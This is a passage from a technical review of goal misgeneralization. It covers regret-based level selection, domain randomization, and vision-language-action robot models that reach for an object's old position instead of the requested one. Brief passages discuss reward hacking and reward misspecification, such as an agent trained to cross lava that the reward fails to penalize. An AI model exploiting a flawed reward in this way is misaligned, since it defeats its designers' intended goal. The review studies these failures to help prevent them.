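In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than ordinary domain randomization. This was the clearest failure of a regret-based method in the study, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute it to the estimate. The estimate detects poor performance in a level only if the agent has at some point done better there. With ten keys and three chests, an agent that prefers keys is unlikely to open the chests quickly by chance. If its best attempt is no better than its usual one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret may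 be large. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse by giving the adversary more ways to optimize for misleading estimates.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) had already found problems with two common estimates of regret in a robot-navigation game. One compares the best return so far with the critic's predictions, and the other averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the critic predicted. Both were poor at identifying levels the agent could still learn from, and they tended to favour levels it could already solve. True regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it.

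They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. If p is the agent's success rate in a level,

$$\text{learnability}=p(1-p)$$

which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method tries thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and mixes them with new random levels in training. It outperformed domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability, since exact regret is out of reach in complex environments.

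These results concern how many levels agents can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and there is reason to doubt it would work well. A mouse that always takes the same route to the corner will, in any given maze, either always reach the cheese on the way or always miss it. Its success rate is therefore 1 or 0, and learnability is zero in both cases. Even if the mouse stumbles on the cheese in 5% of attempts, learnability is only 0.0475, compared with a maximum of 0.25, while regret is close to its maximum. Learnability might still help early in training, before the mouse has settled on the corner. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more general problem that a level the agent always fails scores zero even if it is solvable. One alternative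 is to train a separate policy for each level to find out what is achievable, but this takes a lot of computation.

A more promising estimate comes from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Suppose the critic's estimate V is accurate, the environment contains no randomness, and an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If one of those states was worth more than the agent's starting position, a better policy could have gone there on purpose and then continued as usual. The agent's regret is therefore at least

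$$\max_{n}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{n}V(s_n)\right)-V(s_0)$$

The estimate used in practice averages similar calculations along the whole path. It gives a high score to levels where the agent did worse than the critic had predicted.

They tested it in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to fetch a key. The random generator rarely produces such mazes. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with the two older estimates, and learnability did poorly too. With the new estimate, replay outperformed all the earlier methods. A learned generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

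Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not whether they had learned a proxy goal, but their regret estimate might suit that problem too. In CoinRun, the critic learned to predict reward at the end wall whether or not the coin was there. If a mouse's critic similarly predicts reward in the corner, it will be wrong whenever the mouse reaches an empty corner, and the new estimate should register this error as regret. The older estimate would miss it because it counts only outcomes that are better than predicted. However, the new estimate is set to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to keep out impossible levels. The agent would therefore have to solve a level at least once by luck before the estimate could flag that level.

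*TRACED* (2025) instead adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in a level. Like learnability, this measure could help teach skills and still not reveal which goal the agent has learned, because a mouse may accurately predict where each move will take it and still go to the wrong place.

### Whether training reaches the minimax policy

Even a perfect estimate of regret would not guarantee that training finds the policy described in the second theorem. Earlier guarantees for unsupervised environment design assumed that training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one because it trains neural networks for both the agent and the adversary.

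The adversary in their own method is much simpler. It keeps a list of levels with a probability for each, and repeatedly shifts probability towards levels with higher regret. A bonus for spreading out the probabilities keeps it from always choosing the same level. They prove that, if the adversary adjusts much faster than the agent, training eventually finds a policy that small changes can barely improve.

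This is progress, but it doesn't establish what the second theorem requires. A policy that small changes cannot improve may still be far from the best one, and "go to the corner" could be such a policy. The proof also assumes a fixed list of levels, but most of the experiments used a version that replaces low-scoring levels with new ones.

In the one environment where Monette and colleagues could calculate regret, their method did much better than any other on the hardest solvable levels when it used true regret. In a more complex environment where they could not calculate regret, their method improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability. Choosing levels by regret therefore seems to be a sound idea, but one that is only as useful as researchers' estimates of regret are accurate.

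### Levels that the adversary can reach

The second theorem covers only the levels that the designer lets the adversary choose from. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, neither prioritized level replay nor the main version of ACCEL could find any, even with a perfect estimate of regret, and the agents learned the proxy goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied ACCEL's rules for editing levels:

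| Edit rule | Effect on a copied level |
|---|---|
| Main version | Stays ordinary or distinguishing, as it was |
| Constant | Becomes distinguishing with probability α, otherwise ordinary |
| Binomial | Follows the main version's rule about 35% of the time and the constant rule otherwise |
| Unrestricted | Gets a random cheese position, or a random choice between many keys and many chests |

The constant rule worked less well than the main version, because most copies of a rare distinguishing level turned back into ordinary ones. The binomial rule's results fell in between. With the unrestricted rule and either estimate of regret, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the generator produced no such levels.

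This success shows that an adversary can make up for a bad level distribution, but somebody still had to write an edit rule that moves the cheese. A designer who had thought of that could also have randomized the cheese's position in the generator, and agents trained only on distinguishing levels did learn to go to the cheese. Regret-based methods are more useful when the designer can vary many things without knowing which of them matter, because the designer doesn't have to identify the proxy goal or decide how often each unusual level should appear. But if no setting or edit rule can move the cheese, no method of choosing levels will reveal that the agent is heading for the corner.

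Partial variation in the cheese's position may sometimes be enough. In another experiment, the rare distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, and the researchers then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every region size they tried. The regret-based methods trained agents more often on the rare levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agents to go to the cheese wherever it was in the maze.

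If every level available before deployment is ordinary, the agent needs another safeguard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

### The reward in unusual levels

The method also assumes that the reward function is correct in the levels the adversary finds. Designers are most likely to have made a mistake in unusual levels, as with the robot whose designer never thought of lava. Suppose the generator can produce lava, but the reward function has no penalty for crossing it. An agent that walks around the lava takes longer than necessary according to the written reward, so it has positive regret. The adversary would then choose more levels with lava, and training would teach the agent to walk straight through it. Under domain randomization, the same mistake would matter less if lava were rare.

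Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a related use of minimax regret, for a written reward that is correlated with the true one to an unknown degree. The policy would be trained to keep its regret low across the possible degrees of correlation. The adversary would then vary the relation between the two rewards, either in addition to the walls and the cheese or instead of them. The paper offers this as a direction for further research, and somebody would still have to specify the range of possible correlations.

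## Domain randomization as a statement of what does not matter

Regret is hard to estimate for a robot, so most roboticists use domain randomization, which was the baseline in the regret experiments. They choose the distribution of simulator settings themselves. If a designer randomizes a block's colour without changing the reward, they are in effect treating colour as irrelevant to the task, and the robot learns to treat blocks of every colour alike, whether or not the designer meant it to.

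### From sensor noise to randomized physics

Muratore and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s. Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors, and in 1995 they achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi later argued that a controller that works reliably in such a simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate the simulation is. More recent methods vary the simulator's own parameters. Tobin and colleagues did this for images in 2017, and later that year Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did it for physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They trained it in four steps:

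1. They chose 95 parameters to randomize, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, and the height of the table.
2. They chose a range for each one. The arm's parts could weigh between a quarter and four times their default mass, the puck's friction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5, and the table could be 73 to 77 centimetres high.
3. At the start of each episode, the program drew a value for every parameter, along with a target and a starting position for the puck. Most values then stayed the same until the episode ended, but sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step.
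4. The policy attempted the task, and the training algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward. The reward was 0 at each step when the puck was within a set distance of the target, and −1 otherwise.

The program repeated the last two steps for about 100 million time steps, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster. The policy then succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, without any training on it.

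This training maximizes the average over levels introduced earlier. Here a level is one complete set of simulator settings, ξ, and p is the distribution the designer chose:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right]$$

Each episode τ lasts T steps. The policy usually doesn't receive ξ as an input, so it has to work for whatever value of ξ the program draws.

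Roboticists still work this way. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its robot simulator, lists domain randomization among the built-in tools. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which is about a four-legged robot that explores mazes, randomizes gravity, friction, and the robot's mass and motor strength. It also delays the robot's height measurements by up to 60 milliseconds and occasionally pushes the robot.

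### What each kind of variation teaches

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides domain randomization into visual and dynamics randomization. A finer division makes it easier to see what a policy can learn from each kind of factor.

| Factor | Examples | What a policy can learn from the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Textures, lighting, background | To act without relying on colours or surface patterns |
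| Camera | Position, angle, field of view | To locate objects relative to each other, rather than by their place in the picture |
| Layout | Starting positions, targets, clutter, terrain | To find the target instead of repeating one movement |
| Object properties | Size, mass, friction | To handle objects safely whatever their weight, or to find out how heavy they are |
| Robot dynamics | Joint damping, motor strength | To allow for motors that are stronger or weaker than expected |
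| Sensing and delay | Noise, late readings, late commands | Not to depend on a single reading or an immediate response |

The effect is simplest when the factor doesn't affect the right action, as with the texture of a table. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, give a formal argument for this case. Suppose a network must predict an object's position from pictures with random textures. The network's average error is smallest on one of those textures. A network that treated every picture as if it had that texture would do at least as well overall, so a network that ignores texture can be as good as any other. The proof assumes that the network can separate texture from position, an assumption they call idealistic. It also doesn't show that training will find the network that ignores texture.

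The same paper describes a training method in which randomization backfired. The network had to match frames from a simulated video with later frames from the same video. Each video had its own random textures, so texture helped identify the right match, and the network learned to represent it. The researchers fixed this by giving the later frames new textures. Random variation therefore teaches a network to ignore a feature only if it doesn't help with the training task.

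Friction, unlike texture, can change which action is best. A single observation of a puck at rest doesn't reveal how easily it slides, so a policy without memory has to use one way of pushing that works tolerably across the whole range of friction. A policy with memory can push the puck, see how far it goes and adjust the next push. On the real arm, Peng and colleagues found that a policy with memory succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 67% for one without, though the second figure comes from only 12 trials. When they attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time.

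Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, explain why memory helps. They treat the simulator as a set of environments. Each episode uses one picked at random, and the agent doesn't know which. The best policy therefore generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode. If the set is finite and its environments are clearly different, this policy's regret in the real world grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length, because the agent can identify its environment early and act almost perfectly from then on.

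The theorem requires that the real world be one of the simulated environments and that the agent can get from any situation to any other within a limited time. A robot that can learn that stairs are slippery only by falling down them may not meet the second condition, because it may not recover from the fall.

Memory can only help with a property that stays the same for a while. If friction changed at random at every step, a robot could learn nothing about the next push from the last one. Muratore and colleagues report that most researchers draw physical parameters once per episode, without a rigorous theoretical reason. A practical reason is that some changes make no sense in the middle of an episode. If the cubes in a stack suddenly changed size, they would overlap or lose contact. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) draws joint stiffness and damping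 only once per parallel simulation, at the start of training, which limits how many different robots the policy practises with. In a simple class of control problems, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, found that drawing new systems throughout training gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set.

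A policy may rely on anything that doesn't vary, and sometimes the designer wants it to. Tobin and colleagues deliberately kept the table's height fixed in their simulated images. Their network had to judge distance from a single uncalibrated camera, and a known height reduced the problem to finding a position on a flat surface. This was reasonable for a robot that always works at the same table. On a higher table, the network would probably have put objects in the wrong place.

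### Two ways to get a sorting task wrong

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to put cubes in the left bin and cylinders in the right one. In the simulator, every cube is red and every cylinder is blue. The designer randomizes the lighting, the camera, the friction and the motors, but not the colours. Sorting by shape and sorting by colour therefore both earn full reward in every training level. If the robot learns to sort by colour, it will put a blue cube in the wrong bin, and because the lighting was randomized in training, it will do so reliably in any lighting.

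Another designer uses the same simulator but wants red objects on the left and blue ones on the right, whatever their shape. The reward code checks whether the cube ended up on the left and the cylinder on the right, which is correct as long as the cube is red and the cylinder is blue. The designer then randomizes the colours of all objects, as people often do to prepare a vision system for the real world. The code now rewards putting the cube on the left even when it is blue. Colour no longer helps to predict the right bin, so the robot learns to sort by shape. Its training score can still be perfect, so the designer gets no warning. If both objects had been cubes, the robot could only have guessed, and the low score would have revealed the mistake.

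The designer could fix this by making the code check each object's current colour. With random colours, shape would then no longer predict the right bin, so the robot would have to look at the colour to earn the reward. Randomizing colour can therefore teach a robot either to ignore colour or to pay attention to it, depending on whether the reward changes with the colour. Tobin and colleagues' detectors learned to ignore it. All objects had random textures in training, so the networks could identify an object only by its size and shape, which is enough to find a pyramid but not to find the red object.

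Randomizing each factor separately can cause a similar problem, even if each range is realistic on its own. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong invariances, so it learns to ignore differences that matter. For instance, if large boxes are usually heavier than small ones in a real warehouse, but the simulator draws size and weight independently, a robot will learn that size doesn't predict weight. Lee recommends building plausible dependencies between parameters into the distribution.

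### Ranges are also weights

Designers often choose a range to cover everything that might happen. But the objective is an average, so the distribution also determines how much each possibility counts. Suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait or a careful one, and that it earns the following rewards:

| Policy | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Average with 10% slippery | Average with 50% slippery |
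|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Careful gait | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Test the floor, then choose | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 7.5 |

If the robot has no memory, it can use only one of the first two policies. The fast gait has the higher average when 10% of floors are slippery, and the careful gait does when 50% are. Their averages are equal when 3/7 of floors, or about 43%, are slippery. Both distributions have the same two floors and the same reward function, so only the designer's choice of proportions changes which gait has the higher average.

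If the robot has memory, it can take a trial step, which loses half a point in this example, and then choose its gait. This is the best policy when half the floors are slippery. When only 10% are, the trial step loses slightly more than it gains. It is worthwhile only when more than 12.5% of floors are slippery. So even if a generator includes slippery floors and the network has a memory, training may not favour a policy that adapts to them.

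The distribution used to draw values from a range can have as large an effect as the range itself. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, which makes a value between 0.1 and 0.2 as likely as one between 1 and 2. About 50% of values drawn this way are below 0.7, compared with about 12% if they were drawn uniformly from the same range.

A designer can also replace the average with another objective. Nguyen-Le and Matni contrast domain randomization with robust control, an older approach that prepares for the worst case and so is often too cautious. In the example, the careful gait has the highest worst-case reward, however rare slippery floors are. Minimax regret instead favours testing the floor, which never scores more than half a point below the best policy for that floor. He and Xu describe an intermediate method, EPOpt, which maximizes the average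 over only the worst-scoring part of the distribution. They judge that such caution helps when failure has serious consequences and conditions are unknown, but otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

Very wide ranges can make a policy cautious even under the ordinary objective. Lee points out that actions safe for widely different robots may be slow or imprecise on the designer's actual robot. The advice is to measure the real robot first and then randomize only what remains uncertain.

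### Widening the ranges as the policy improves

He and Xu's survey of work up to November 2026 describes the choice of ranges as still largely empirical, meaning people mostly find them by trial and error. Several methods automate part of this process, each with its own criterion for a good range.

OpenAI's robotics team introduced automatic domain randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). In 2018, the team had trained a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions, which took months of adjusting the randomization by hand. The new method starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. It then repeatedly sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others from their current ranges and tests the policy. It moves that end outwards by a fixed step if the policy's average number of successes is above a high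 threshold, and inwards if it is below a low one.

The team scored policies on the block task by how many turns in a row they completed on the real hand, up to a maximum of 50, averaged over ten trials. A policy trained with the hand-chosen ranges from 2018 scored 2.7. One trained with the automatic method for the same length of time scored 13.3, and the longest-trained policy scored 32. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody had readjusted the hand-chosen ranges after changes to the robot and the simulator. The original 2018 policy had scored 18.8 when it was new but only 4 when the team retested it.

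The team suspected that wide ranges worked because the network couldn't memorize a separate solution for every environment and had to learn to adapt during an episode. The designer still has to choose the parameters, the thresholds, the size of each step and the reward. The method also draws each parameter independently, so it cannot capture correlations such as large boxes tending to be heavy.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea to train walking robots. A single number between 0 and 1 scales all the ranges. It rises by 0.01 when the robot completes an episode without falling and stays close to the requested speed, and otherwise falls by 0.01. The designer sets the final ranges, and the robot's success determines only how soon training reaches them.

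Both methods add variation where the policy already succeeds, while regret-based methods select levels where it does badly. This difference could affect which goal the policy learns. Suppose a robot has learned to sort by colour instead of shape, and one parameter controls the share of blue cubes. Raising that share would lower the robot's score, so automatic domain randomization might keep blue cubes rare, even though training on them would teach the robot to sort by shape.

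### Looking for settings that change the behaviour

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz et al., 2019) keeps the ranges fixed but changes how often the agent practises with each setting. The policy runs in both a reference environment and randomized ones, and a second network learns to tell the two kinds of episode apart. A sampling program earns reward for proposing settings that the second network can easily distinguish from the reference. The method assumes that a policy probably has trouble in settings where it behaves unusually.

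They demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Landing is harder with a weak engine. Agents trained on strengths sampled uniformly from the whole range failed to generalize to weak engines, while agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the whole range. The active method did nearly as well as training on 8 to 11, even though nobody specified in advance which eng​ine strengths were hard. The designer still has to choose the parameters, the ranges and the reference environment.

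However, unusual behaviour isn't always bad. For example, a robot should move more slowly on ice than on a dry floor. This method might also fail to detect a robot that wrongly ignores colour, because the robot makes the same movements whatever the colour, unless the record of each episode includes the colour.

### Fitting the simulator to reality

Other methods use data from the real robot. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduced SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution until the robot's movements in simulation match its movements in reality. As He and Xu explain, SimOpt doesn't need to measure reward in the real world. BayRn (Muratore and colleagues, 2021) does, because it searches for the distribution whose trained policy gets the most reward on the real robot. It uses Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding good settings in few trials.

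With both SimOpt and BayRn, the designer still decides which parameters to adjust, as well as which real movements to compare in SimOpt and which real tasks to measure in BayRn. Both methods make the simulator more like the place where the researchers collected the data, which is useful for friction or motor delays but can be unhelpful for goals. If every cube in the laboratory is red, a simulator with only red cubes will match it perfectly, and a policy that sorts by colour will earn full reward in both.

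### Asking a language model

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for much of the design work. The model first writes a reward function based on a description of the task and some safety instructions, and the system trains a policy with it, without randomization. It then tests this policy while changing one physical parameter at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that parameter. Finally, the language model chooses which parameters to randomize and a range for each within those limits. It proposes several combinations, and the system trains a new policy on each.

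On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies trained with a reward function and ranges designed by people. The researchers also trained a robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had designed a reward function or ranges. Each policy had trained on a different distribution, so the simulation scores were not comparable, and the researchers had to test the policies on the real robot to choose between the language model's proposals.

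In DrEureka, tests find the limits within which the first policy still works, and a language model then chooses the final ranges using general knowledge of physics, so no single objective sets them. People still provide the task description, the safety instructions, the simulator and the definition of success. But the language model writes the reward function and chooses what varies, which are the two parts of the specification that determine which goals fit the training levels.

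This could help with the sorting task, because a language model given the instruction "put the red objects on the left" might avoid randomizing colour unless it also changed the reward. A standard list of visual randomizations would include colour regardless. The DrEureka experiments don't test this, because they randomized physical properties and measured how well robots walked, balanced and turned a cube. According to He and Xu, it is an open question whether language models can take over safety-critical choices of this kind.

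## What happens to robots when a factor is left fixed

When roboticists stop randomizing a factor, the robot they train usually succeeds less often in new conditions. The robot may simply be clumsier, so that it goes for the right object and drops it. It may also be going for something else, such as the place where the object stood in training. The success rate combines the two:

$$P(\text{success})\approx P(\text{right target})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{right target})$$

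The formula is approximate because a robot sometimes goes for the wrong thing first and then recovers. Most robot studies report only the left-hand side, so a robot that always picks the right object but drops it half the time gets the same score as one that never drops anything but picks the wrong object half the time.

### An excavator and its soil

In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to dig obstacles out of the ground. Before each scoop, the policy receives a depth map of the terrain and a map that marks the obstacle. It then chooses where to dig, how deep to go and how far to drag the bucket. The simulator randomizes the soil and terrain, the obstacle's shape and physical properties, and the camera's viewpoint and noise.

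The researchers fixed one group at a time and tested the resulting policies in the fully randomized simulator. They trained five policies per condition and gave each policy 100 trials with each of seven obstacle shapes.

| Groups fixed in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.2% |
| Camera | 76.5% |
| Obstacle | 69.2% |
| Soil | 61.4% |
| All three | 32.5% |

Fixing the soil reduced success most, from 89.2% to 46.4%, for the largest obstacle, which measured 70 centimetres in each direction. On a real 12-ton excavator, policies trained with full randomization succeeded more than 90% of the time, while those trained with all three groups fixed succeeded less than 20% of the time.

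These failures look like clumsiness. The policy's input shows where the obstacle is, and even the least randomized training varied the obstacle's starting position, so always digging in one spot would have earned little reward. Kadokawa and colleagues also observed that policies trained with all three groups fixed sometimes started near the obstacle but then kept digging in similar places. But they did not count how often the bucket went to the right place, so the table is not enough to confirm this interpretation.

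### Adding one factor at a time

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from a simulator with nothing randomized and adding factors to it. They studied a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and puts out robot movements. For each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell or stacking two bowls, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations. The researchers then tested it on a real two-armed robot, in more than 10,000 trials across the whole study. Averaged over the five tasks, the real robot's success rates were:

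| Randomized in training | Drawn once per episode | Redrawn every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% | Not tested |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Table height | 26.6% | Not tested |
| All five | 37.8% | Not tested |

Randomizing table height and camera position helped most, although the table moved by at most 3 centimetres and the camera by at most 1. Changing the background or camera position at every frame helped further. The researchers did not do this with the table or the distracting objects, since moving them partway through an action would have disrupted it. Tobin and colleagues deliberately fixed their table's height, but a robot arm that has to press a bell can then learn to stop at that height without looking.

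Jin and colleagues suggest that redrawing settings every frame directs the model's attention to the relevant objects. That would help the model choose targets, but they measured only whether it completed the task. This limitation is clearest in the task of hitting a block with a hammer, where every policy trained only on demonstrations failed all 60 of its trials when distracting objects were on the table, including the policy trained with all five factors randomized. The arm may have reached for a distractor, or reached for the hammer and missed.

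Another of their experiments suggests that the failures came from clumsiness. They trained a slightly modified model on demonstrations from the unrandomized simulator, then let it practise there by reinforcement learning. Its average success on the real robot rose from 5.6% to 33.4%. The practice used the same background, lighting, camera position and table height, so the gain is easier to explain as better skill than as a corrected target. Randomizing the simulator during this practice raised the average to 42.8%.

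### Several gaits for one flat floor

A fixed factor can also leave a robot's method undetermined, even when its target is clear. A four-legged robot can cross a flat floor at the requested speed with many different gaits. If all the training floors are flat, the reward may hardly favour one gait over another, even though some gaits will make the robot trip on a step and others won't.

Gabriel Margolis and Pulkit Agrawal used this in *Walk These Ways* (2022). They trained a single policy to perform many gaits that all solve the same flat-ground task. The gaits generalize differently, so an operator can switch gaits on unfamiliar terrain without retraining the policy. A robot that trips on a step is still trying to move at the requested speed, so this is underspecification without a wrong goal. The rate of successful crossings alone would not distinguish this robot from one that had turned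 towards the wrong place.

### Randomization as intervention

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang et al., 2020) formalizes the idea that randomization can correct what a robot responds to, as well as make it less clumsy. It describes each randomized factor as an intervention, in the sense used in causal inference. For example, a background colour may happen to accompany reward in the training images. If the designer changes the background and the reward stays the same, the colour was not a cause of the reward.

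A theorem adapted from causal inference shows that the variables that directly cause reward can be identified if training includes an intervention on every variable and reward depends linearly on the variables. The interventions don't have to be realistic, so a texture that no real table has will do. But the theorem offers no guarantee about a factor that the designer leaves fixed.

They consider an intervention safe if it leaves the rewards and the effects of actions unchanged. They warn that if a robot's task is to reach a red goal, changing the goal's colour can make the image inconsistent with the reward. In their own training scenes, they varied the background and the table's colour but kept the appearance of the arm and the target fixed.

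Their method, IBIT, adds a further training objective to the randomization. The network learns to represent two situations similarly if they are close by this measure:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j,a)\big)\Big]$$

R is the reward for taking action a in a situation, P gives the probabilities of what happens next, and W is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, calculated using d. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The distance between two pictures of the same scene with different wallpaper is zero, so the network learns to ignore the wallpaper. Mozifian and colleagues found that this method transferred better than randomization alone, both to new simulated scenes and to a real arm.

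IBIT would probably not have helped the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The method has to learn R from training levels, and none of them showed the end wall without a coin, so it could not have learned that the coin mattered rather than the wall.

### Moving the soup

The closest robot parallel to the CoinRun experiment comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. Vision-language-action models learn these tasks from demonstrations, without a reward function, but the ambiguity is the same as in CoinRun. The soup stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration of its task, so "pick up the soup" and "pick up what is in that place" call for the same movements. The soup's position is nearly fixed in the standard test too. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test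 tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where objects start.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before. They presented these cases as examples and counted only successes, over 50 episodes per task. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test nearly always failed once objects had moved, although the strongest of the three, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks.

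In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two layout changes separately. For five of their ten models, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it a lot. When they changed which object the instruction named, success fell almost to zero, and in the episodes they examined, the arm still tended to go for the original object.

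Both teams concluded that the models had memorized positions or movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by several members of Zhou's team, notes that examples like these do not establish memorization as the cause.

### Where the gripper first closes

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed for six models, whether or not the robot went on to complete the task. They used five tasks and altered them in two ways. In one, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and changed the instruction to ask for a different object in it.

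| Model | Episodes of each kind | After a swap: old place | After a swap: requested object | After a new request: place for the scene's original task | After a new request: new object's place in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
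| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

After a swap, the first five models closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested object. π0.5 found the moved object 42 times. In 14 of those, the object was where another task's object usually is, so the arm may have gone there because the location was familiar.

The swap alone cannot show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, but the new requests can. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA still carried on with the scene's original task despite the new instruction. The three π models responded to the instruction, but went to where the newly requested object had stood in the demonstrations for that object. The models had therefore learned at least two different proxies, "the usual place in this scene" and "the usual place for this word", both of which lead to the right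 object in the unaltered tasks.

After a swap, another object occupies the old place, and an arm might be drawn to any object there. Zhang and colleagues therefore also moved three objects and left their old places empty. When the object had moved less than 20 centimetres, π0.5 first closed its gripper on it in every episode. This fell to 55% of episodes at 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% beyond that. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. This resembles the behaviour of the maze agent, which headed for the top right corner but often turned aside for cheese nearby.

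That distance effect can make a benchmark misleading. π0 first closed on the right object in 90.4% of LIBERO-Plus's altered layouts, but in none of 500 episodes after a swap. Many of the altered layouts only add objects or shift the target, so an arm that heads for the usual place may still get close enough to find it. Few of those layouts are distinguishing levels, in the terms used for mazes.

### A goal or a replayed movement

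Starting the arm somewhere else, like starting a mouse elsewhere in a maze, can show whether it is heading for the old place or only repeating a movement. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests changes to the robot's starting state and calibration, which lowered π0's success from 63.8% to 19.2%, but π0.5's only from 93.3% to 85.0%. So π0 may be largely replaying movements, in which case saying that its goal is the old place would overstate its competence. π0.5 adapts its movements and still usually goes to the old place after a swap, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

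Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of π0.5. When an object moved, the part of the network that processes its name attended to the new position at about 6.4 times the average for the image. The model had located the object, but the arm still usually went elsewhere. They traced this to two routes by which the instruction reaches the part of the network that produces movements: one through the image, where the name is matched to an object, and one direct.

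The researchers blocked each route in turn over 200 episodes with swapped objects, using a stricter count that excluded times the gripper closed at another task's usual location. π0.5 reached for the moved object 29 times with neither route blocked, never with the route through the image blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked. In unaltered scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference. The arm still reached for the right object in 199 of 200 episodes, so training had put little pressure on the model to stop using the direct route.

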